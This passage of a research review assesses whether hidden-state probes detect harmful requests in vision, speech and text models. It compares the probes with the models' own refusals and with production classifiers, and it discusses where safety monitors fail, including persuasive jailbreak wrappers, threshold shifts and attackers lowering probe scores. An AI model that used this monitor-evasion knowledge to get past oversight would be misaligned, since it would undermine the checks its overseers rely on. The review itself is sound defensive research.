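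Pictures therefore seem to trigger refusal partly through the same neurons as text. Something else must also contribute, because Gemma 4 refused 89.1% of the harmful pictures and would still have refused about 63% with its text neurons off. The search found no picture neurons in that model, possibly because the remaining refusals depend on many neurons with small effects, which a search for individually important neurons would miss.

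The search for picture neurons may also have relied too heavily on one collection, which supplied 82.5% of its harmful images. Switching off these neurons lowered refusals by up to 40 points on other images from the same pool but had little effect on new images. In some models, switching off the text neurons mostly removed stock refusal phrases, so those neurons may control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

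The number of text neurons doesn't grow steadily with model size. Li and colleagues found 48 in Qwen3-VL 2B, 92 in the 8B model and 73 in the 32B model.

They also claim that safety information about text lies in about five directions, while information about pictures needs at least 50. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL don't support this well. The table shows how many percentage points refusals fell when they removed the directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs, and when they removed the same number of random directions.

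| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Pictures | Pictures, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

For pictures, removing one direction has an effect 25 points larger than removing a random one. With 50 directions, the gap is 28 points, so a single direction accounts for most of it. The effects of removing chosen and random directions both seem to grow up to 50 directions. For text, removing even 100 directions hardly affects refusals, so it is hard to say how many directions text refusal depends on.

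### Which layers separate harmful inputs

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, propose that vision-language models fail because they assess safety before they have understood the scene. They looked for attention heads whose removal strongly changed the last layer's hidden states on 100 refused harmful examples, excluding those whose removal had as much effect on 100 harmless ones. Most of the important heads were in early layers. Disabling the top five made the models comply, on average, with 47% more of the inputs they had refused.

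Wang and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the last token's hidden states in MiniGPT-v2 7B. Harmful and harmless inputs overlapped in early layers, separated around layer 15 and overlapped again in late layers. Their method takes the more informative states from the middle layers and projects them onto the earlier layers that contain the safety heads. A linear probe at the last layer then flags harmful inputs before the model replies. Wang and colleagues report that the method reduced successful attacks by 97% on average, using 5% of the data. That figure is for the whole method, so it doesn't separate the effect of the projection from the effect of blocking inputs the probe flags.

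The maps are weak evidence that late layers lose the distinction. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make classes overlap even when a flat boundary separates them in the full space. The separation in the middle layers may also have little to do with harm. The harmful inputs came from three safety datasets, including one with requests presented as images, and the harmless ones came from science questions and ordinary photographs, so a model could separate them by the type of image.

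Li and colleagues found safety processing later in the model, with most text safety neurons in the MLPs of middle layers. Both findings could be correct if early attention heads collect information that MLPs use later. In that case, the model would not finish assessing safety before it understood the scene.

### Reading refusal words from hidden states

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measured how close a model is to refusing at each layer. They listed tokens common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and built a vector r with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry is 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others. They then took the matrix W that a model normally applies to its final hidden state to score possible next tokens, and applied it to the last token's hidden state at every layer. The reading at layer ℓ is

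F(ℓ) = cos(W h(ℓ), r)

F is higher when the hidden state favours refusal words over other words. The method uses a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers where F differs most between the two groups. The final score is the area under the curve of F across those layers. If three neighbouring layers give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the area is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. The method trains no classifier, but it needs labelled examples to choose the layers.

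For LLaVA, an open vision-language model, the score had an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with images, and 0.868 on XSTest, which contains only text. The AUROCs were 0.991 and 0.834 for CogVLM, and 0.910 and 0.762 for Qwen-VL. Like the probes in earlier sections, the score did worse on XSTest's hard negatives.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weaker for jailbreaks than for direct requests and peaked in later layers. Adding generated images delayed the peak further, and later peaks were associated with more successful attacks. They conclude that combining image and text delays the model's safety response. The evidence is only correlational, though, and readings from early layers are hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues converted hidden states into tokens in a similar way, the share of tokens that were readable words rose sharply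 only after the middle layers. A low early reading may just mean that the hidden state is not yet in a form that W can decode.

Harm and refusal can be separate signals, so a low score doesn't show that the model has failed to recognize the harm. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also caution that the score doesn't give the probability of a refusal. Their version of the word list includes terms about risk as well as refusal.

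Researchers used HiddenDetect to study harm that a model has to infer from a situation. Their benchmark has 75 scenes in five visual styles, each with a question that never states the harmful aim. Eight models gave harmful help in 45.6% to 72.3% of cases. In three models, they compared the HiddenDetect readings for these scenes with those for harmful requests accompanied by related pictures. The readings followed similar curves across the layers, but in the last third of the layers they were lower for the scenes. This difference was statistically significant in Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3.5 8B but not in LLaVA 13B.

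A weaker refusal signal would fit the high rate of harmful answers. However, when Wu and colleagues made InternVL begin its reply with one of two fixed openings, the scenes scored higher than the related pictures with one opening and lower with the other. The score therefore depends partly on how the reply begins.

A weak refusal signal would also limit methods that try to amplify refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening refusal when a hidden state points along a refusal direction, and strengthening acceptance otherwise. If a dangerous scene produces no refusal signal, this rule would push the model towards helping.

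### Safe replies without understanding

Röttger and colleagues gave the MSTS prompts to ten vision-language models in August 2024, and people sorted the replies. A reply was "safe by design" if it warned against the activity, refused, or discussed when the activity would be acceptable. It was "safe by accident" if it was harmless for another reason, such as the model misunderstanding the picture. When a user showed xGen-MM a picture of dishwasher tablets and said they planned to eat them, the model replied that it had no information about what the user was going to eat.

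The table shows results for six of the models. The last column counts refusals that gave no reason, which the study treats as safe by design.

| Model | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Refused without a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGen-MM | 14.0% | 54.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 7.3% | 53.0% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM 2.6 | 7.3% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Cambrian 8B | 2.5% | 13.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 5.5% | 16.2% |
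| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM gave the same share of unsafe replies, but Qwen2-VL was safe by accident far more often. Excluding accidentally safe replies, about 16% of Qwen2-VL's replies were unsafe, compared with 8% of MiniCPM's. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models like Qwen2-VL might become less safe if they understood more. All ten models are now old, and newer ones probably misunderstand fewer of these simple prompts.

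MiniCPM understood the prompts better when text replaced the pictures. Its unsafe replies fell from 7.3% to 2.5%, and its accidentally safe ones from 9.0% to 2.3%. GPT-4o's unsafe replies stayed at 1.0%, but its accidentally safe ones fell from 5.5% to 0.5%. So at least for MiniCPM, some of the unsafe replies came from having to get the meaning from a picture.

Lee and colleagues separate recognition from refusal more strictly, using one language model to judge whether a reply shows awareness of the specific danger and another to judge whether it withholds help. A reply that shows awareness and withholds help counts as a genuine refusal, while one that withholds help without showing awareness is a "blind refusal". A reply that helps is "informed compliance" if it shows awareness of the danger and "deflection" if it doesn't.

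These categories match the four combinations of recognition and behaviour introduced at the start of the report, but they are based on the reply instead of the hidden states. If a model only says that it can't help, MSTS counts the reply as safe by design, while the recognition judge counts it as blind. The model may have recognised the danger without mentioning it, so the reply alone doesn't show which label is right. A probe on the same run could help.

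### Detecting harm in the combination

Lee and colleagues also tested whether hidden states reveal harm that exists only in the combination of picture and text, using SIUO, a set of 167 such prompts. In one, a person asks for the warmest place to put their hands, and the picture shows a fire. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave safe replies to only 26.3% of these prompts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on about 1,400 examples, half of them refusals of dangerous combinations, this rose to 69.5%.

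Lee and colleagues made harmless versions of each SIUO prompt by replacing the picture, the text or both. They used nine methods to find directions that separate the harmful originals from these versions. Four methods reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out prompts. Removing the directions these four found lowered the share of safe replies by only 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for random directions. Removing the directions found by some of the other methods had a much larger effect, but mainly because the model could no longer write coherent text. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harm arising from the combination of picture and text separately from deciding to refuse.

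However, the perfect AUROC doesn't establish recognition, because a probe could reach it without any information about what the picture and text mean together. Suppose a probe adds 1 to the score if the picture is from SIUO and 1 if the text is. An original prompt scores 2 and every harmless version scores 0 or 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison retains much of the separate effects of picture and text. A harder test would combine the picture of the fire with the text from a different SIUO prompt, such as a question about making a flight more comfortable. Both parts would come from SIUO, but the combination would be harmless.

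If the probes did pick up these separate effects, it isn't surprising that removing their directions left refusal intact.

### Spoken requests

The evidence on speech is much more limited. It consists mainly of counts of harmful replies, two-dimensional maps, and experiments that remove or add directions, so it includes no reliable measure of how well a harmfulness probe works on spoken requests. It also includes no comparison across model sizes.

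*RedVox* (2026) compared harmful requests given as text, as text accompanied by a recording without speech, and as speech. In open models, harmful replies generally increased in that order. Adding silence or noise to a text request raised the rate of harmful replies by up to 20% for Voxtral, a speech model from Mistral. The request was still text, so a failure to understand speech can't explain this increase. As with blank images, adding another kind of input seems to change whether the model refuses.

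*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) tested where a refusal signal affects the reply. Removing one direction at layer 16 of the language model greatly reduced a score for how much the reply's first token leans towards refusal. Removing up to 16 directions from the adapter's output never had more than 2% of that effect. This suggests that the refusal signal becomes concentrated in the language layers, after the adapter has converted the sound. Those layers may not compute the decision themselves, because the adapter's output could carry the necessary information in a more complex form. The study describes the direction as linked to refusal, not specifically to harmfulness. All the speech was synthetic, though the contrast between layer 16 and the adapter held for three more synthetic voices in Qwen2.5-Omni.

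*SARSteer* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering. It tried to steer audio models with two directions computed from speech. One was the mean difference between harmful and safe recordings, and the other was the mean difference between harmful recordings that the model refused and those it answered. Neither worked well as a defence, so the study used refusal directions from text instead. Two failed mean-difference methods and a two-dimensional map don't establish the paper's conclusion, because other methods or layers might work.

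Synthetic voices can also make a probe look better than it is. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) mapped harmful and harmless recordings using three encoders. In Whisper, which was trained to transcribe speech, the two groups overlapped heavily. An encoder that works on the transcribed words separated them moderately well. WavLM, which captures acoustic features, separated them best because the harmful requests used synthetic speech and the harmless questions used natural speech. A probe trained on such recordings could reach a high AUROC by detecting the synthetic voice. Ruling this out would require the same person to record both requests in each minimal pair.

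## What a probe adds to the model's own behaviour

A model that refuses some requests is already a harm detector, and using it as one takes no extra computation. If it refuses 32 of 100 harmful requests and 4 of 100 harmless ones, its catch rate is 32% and its false-alarm rate is 4%. Suppose a probe on the same model catches 60 of the harmful requests but flags 30 of the harmless ones. To compare the two, a researcher has to raise the probe's threshold until it flags only 4 harmless requests, then count the harmful ones it still catches.

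A probe should also be compared with the model's answer to a direct question about harm. Getting that answer requires an extra run of the model, so a probe that uses much less compute could be worth using even if it were slightly less accurate.

### Refusals as a yardstick

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared harm monitors with the models' own refusals on 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. The 38 monitors included linear probes, small neural networks, refusal directions and Latent Guard, the detector Zhao and colleagues built from their harmfulness score. Half of the monitors read the end of the instruction, and the other half read the end of the template.

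Every monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new requests from familiar sources. These scores were too close to tell the monitors apart, so the researchers used 2,248 reworded prompts. The 1,712 harmful ones included slang and misspelt versions, requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, and jailbreaks. Of the 536 harmless ones, 300 were innocent requests in the same kind of jailbreak wrapper, and 236 were ordinary instructions with an alarming word added, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

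For each model, every monitor uses a threshold at which it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 24 of the 536. The table shows the median share of harmful prompts caught at that threshold. The last column shows the number of models on which a monitor did clearly better or clearly worse than the model's own refusals.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Models better / worse |
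|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% | |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 22.5% | 0 / 13 |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 31.5% | 1 / 1 |
| Small neural network, end of instruction | 36.0% | 2 / 2 |
| Latent Guard, end of template | 43.9% | 12 / 0 |
| Linear probe, end of template | 30.1% | 1 / 7 |
| Word-only classifier | 23.9% | 1 / 11 |
| Text-embedding classifier (linear) | 32.7% | 2 / 1 |
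| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 9 / 2 |

The probes and the two text classifiers had 2,000 training examples per class, while Latent Guard had its original 100. At the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues locate the harm signal, no monitor clearly outperformed the model's own refusals, and the linear probe did about as well as a linear classifier that did not use the model's hidden states. The only large gain came from moving Latent Guard to the end of the template.

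### Harm or the plan to refuse

That gain could mean that Latent Guard detects harm the model doesn't act on, or that it measures the model's refusal decision more precisely than the written reply does. Mishra and colleagues call a monitor faithful if its score depends mainly on how harmful the request is, not on whether the model is going to refuse it. Because harm and refusal usually occur together, the team tested for faithfulness with requests to which the models responded differently.

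Take two models, A and B, and the requests that only one of them refuses. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's monitor predicts A's refusals on those requests, and π_BA the same for B. The test statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both monitors score only the request, they rank the requests in the same way. B refused exactly the requests that A answered, so if this ranking predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, it predicts B's with an AUROC of 0.3, and Π is 0. If each monitor instead predicts its own model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, Π is 0.4. The probability that a model's first word begins a refusal gave a Π of 0.49 on the reworded prompts.

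Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 at the end of the template. Two further checks on a separate set of 1,048 prompts showed the same difference between positions. Among harmful prompts that the same share of the other models refused, the score predicted a model's own refusals with an AUROC of 0.59 at the end of the instruction and 0.76 at the end of the template. In a regression that controlled for harmfulness and the other models' refusals, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.15 at the end of the instruction and by about 4.9 at the end of the template.

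These tests can rule out a monitor but can't prove that it detects harm. A word-only classifier has a Π of 0 because it takes no input from the model. The tests would also miss a refusal plan common to all 15 models, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, of the 38 monitors, those with a Π of at least 0.25 typically caught 4 to 10 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 points more.

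Results with different amounts of training data support the same conclusion. At the end of the template, a linear probe trained on 100 examples per class caught 8.2 points more of the harmful requests than the model's refusals did. With 2,000 examples per class, it caught 2.5 points fewer than the refusals, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The additional harm labels had moved the probe away from the refusal decision.

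Some of the gain at the end of the template also comes from how the study counted refusals, which was by searching replies for stock phrases. Another language model then examined 135 replies to harmful prompts that contained none of these phrases. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in other words. A monitor that flags one of these prompts is counted as catching a prompt the model failed to refuse, even though the model had not really complied. Latent Guard did flag some prompts that models answered in full. Three or four of twelve sampled replies to flagged prompts complied outright, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

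Mishra and colleagues say that better labels would raise the share of harmful prompts that refusals catch, making the monitors at the end of the instruction look worse by comparison. That is likely, but better labels might also reveal more refusals of harmless prompts. The monitors would then be allowed more false alarms, so they would catch more harmful prompts too.

### Where probes do better than refusals

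The pooled result combines kinds of prompt that the models handled very differently. They refused 64.8% of harmful requests in slang or with misspellings, but only 4.7% of those wrapped in a persuasive argument. At the same threshold as before, most probes caught more of the persuasive requests than the models refused, and the best probe at the end of the instruction caught 26%. A linear probe with 2,000 examples per class also ranked these requests better than the text-embedding classifier, by 0.11 AUROC, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models. This is the study's best evidence that the hidden states contain information about harm that a general-purpose text embedding lacks.

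The linear probe at the end of the instruction also did well when the threshold was set using only harmless prompts with alarming words. It caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model's own refusals did, while a neural network on text embeddings caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 4% for the refusals. The probe had learned not to treat alarming words as a sign of harm, probably because its training data included many harmless requests containing them, and instead responded to the wrappers.

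### Model size

Mishra and colleagues don't analyse the effect of model size, but four of their model families include at least two ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models of the same generation. In the table below, AUROC measures how well Latent Guard, applied at the end of the instruction, ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones in the set of 1,048. The last two columns give Latent Guard's catch rate on the reworded prompts minus the catch rate of the model's own refusals, in percentage points.

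| Model | AUROC | Difference, end of instruction | Difference, end of template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.71 | −11.3 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | −12.3 | +7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.83 | −9.5 | +7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 | −9.3 | +13.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.71 | −8.1 | +14.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | −9.6 | +16.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.80 | −6.7 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | −1.8 | +11.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.84 | −17.8 | +6.4 |
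| OLMo 3 32B | 0.88 | −12.4 | +7.0 |

AUROC rises with model size in every family, as Wu and Wei's results would suggest. But at every size, Latent Guard at the end of the instruction catches fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals do. This deficit shrinks with size in Qwen3 and OLMo 3 and shows no clear trend in the other two families. The gain at the end of the template grows slightly with size in all four families, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, and at this position Latent Guard mostly follows the model's refusal decision. So a harm signal that becomes easier to read in larger models doesn't necessarily become more useful as a check on them.

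### How an unmatched comparison flatters a probe

Mishra and colleagues also set the thresholds in a more usual way, on plain harmless requests, and applied them to the reworded prompts. The linear probe now flagged 72% of the persuasive requests and 79% of the jailbreaks that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, while the models refused 4.5% of them. Unusual wording had raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, so the high detection rates don't show that the probe recognises harm the models ignore.

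Testing a probe only on requests that the model answered also favours the probe. The model refused none of these, so even a probe that flagged requests at random would appear to add something.

On AEGIS 2.0, Khatri and colleagues compared their probe's F1 of 83.5 with published scores of 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. They had trained the probe on that dataset's training examples, and they didn't compare the systems at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison shows that a probe can learn a dataset's labels with little compute, but it can't establish the paper's suggestion that the model "already" knows what is harmful.

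### Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues reported a much better result for Latent Guard, which flags a request if its average harmfulness score is positive. Latent Guard caught 42% to 75% of the successful persuasive jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0% to 18%. Latent Guard also passed 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, compared with 50% to 84% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 did better in some cases, including role-play jailbreaks on Qwen2, where it flagged 91.4% and Latent Guard flagged 53.5%.

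The harmless requests in this test were plain questions from XSTest, so the test doesn't show how often Latent Guard would flag a harmless request with a persuasive argument attached. Each detector also used its own fixed threshold. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 ranks persuasive requests almost as well as plain ones but scores them below its threshold. It flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. At matched false-alarm rates, Llama Guard 3 caught about 17 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than Latent Guard, and did better on all 15 models.

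A better argument for Latent Guard is that its harmfulness scores hardly change when a model is fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. Refusals catch little in such a model, so a monitor that still works would add a lot. Mishra and colleagues tested no models fine-tuned in this way, so their result doesn't contradict this. However, Zhao and colleagues tracked only the scores of harmful instructions, and calculating a catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate also requires the scores of harmless ones. Those scores matter because a probe can keep its ranking of requests but flag more harmless ones at the old threshold, as Tsatsos's probes did after distillation.

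### Probes in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests. They also prompted the same model to classify each request as harmful or harmless. The table compares the model's answers with the probe they selected for further tests.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
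| Harmless security requests flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attack requests missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both detectors happen to miss the same share of short attacks. At that miss rate, the probe raises about twice as many false alarms as the model's answer on coding requests but half as many on security requests, so neither is better on both. The model's answer has a lower weighted error, 2.04% against the probe's 2.64%, on a measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Another version of the probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the paper claims that this version outperforms every language model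 tested.

The probe's main advantage is that it is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models. Using Flash only for the probe's uncertain cases cost about a fiftieth as much as using it for everything, though the apparent gain in accuracy has wide error bars. The main comparison doesn't include Gemini's own refusals, so it can't show how many attacks only the probe would stop.

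The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses Claude's hidden states from both the request and the reply to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of some 7,000 attempts by human testers got past the probe. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two worked better than using either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Hidden states therefore seem to provide information that a separate classifier misses in the same exchange. The probe also flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did.

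This is good evidence that the probe adds value beyond a text classifier, but not beyond Claude's own refusals. We can't tell from the 1.4% how many harmful answers the probe itself stopped, because there is no success rate for the same attempts against Claude without a classifier. The probe also reads the reply, so it may catch harmful text after Claude has begun to write it. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that Claude recognised the request as harmful beforehand.

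In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. A trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The table compares the system with two earlier ones, with the cost of the first set to 100.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
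| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic had estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%. Most of the saving comes from the probe sending only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

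The evidence that the probe made the system safer is much weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, and five in 569,000 against the two classifiers without one. At the rate without a probe, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find fewer than two, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper also compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% in earlier published work, but its own measurement for the previous type of system is 0.073%. The version without a probe refused slightly less.

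### Thresholds and attacks on the probe

A threshold can also stop working for the same model when the requests change. At its published threshold, Latent Guard on Gemma 3 12B missed 11% of harmful jailbreaks but flagged 79% of harmless requests in similar wrappers. On Qwen3 32B, the same rule missed 80% of the harmful requests and flagged 3% of the harmless ones.

Length can have the same effect. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of very long ones at the same threshold. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the very long ones. An operator therefore needs harmless examples from the actual traffic, including difficult ones, to set the threshold.

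An attacker can design inputs or train the model specifically to lower a probe's score, so the probe may catch a smaller share of these attacks than of ordinary ones.

### Three claims behind a good score

A high probe score can support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The hidden states contain information about harm | Accuracy on new requests, compared with classifiers that see only the text |
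| The model uses that information | Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction changes behaviour more than a random change does |
| The model judges the request to be harmful | The reading agrees with the model's judgement on hard cases, where topic, wording or refusal suggests the opposite |

The production probes support the first claim for the harms they cover. Their developers trained them for detection, which doesn't require the other two claims to be true. The probe on Claude learned from the verdicts of a separate classifier that enforces a written policy, so a high score means an exchange resembles those the policy forbids. Claude could hold a different view of the exchange, or none. Anthropic suggests thinking of the probe's readings as Claude's "gut intuitions". This is a version of the third claim, and the detection figures don't support it.

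The best evidence for the second claim comes from steering, including the reply inversion task. But steering tests one particular direction, usually a mean difference, and the best detectors often use another. In Mishra and colleagues' study, a linear probe trained on 200 examples had almost the same direction as the mean difference. With 2,000 examples per class, the cosine between them fell to 0.32 at the end of the instruction. Steering with the mean difference therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction found by the probe trained on more data.

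Testing the third claim requires requests on which the simpler explanations fail, such as minimal pairs and harmless requests that the model refuses. For example, Qwen3 8B refused a request to plan the assassination of procrastination. Latent Guard flagged the request at the end of the template but not at the end of the instruction, which would be consistent with the model classifying the request as harmless but refusing it anyway. Checking this would require asking Qwen in a separate conversation whether the request is harmful, and repeating this for many such cases. Mishra and colleagues didn't ask their models about harm, but they cite Tillman and Mossing, who found that prompting a model is a strong baseline and that probes beat it only with enough labels.
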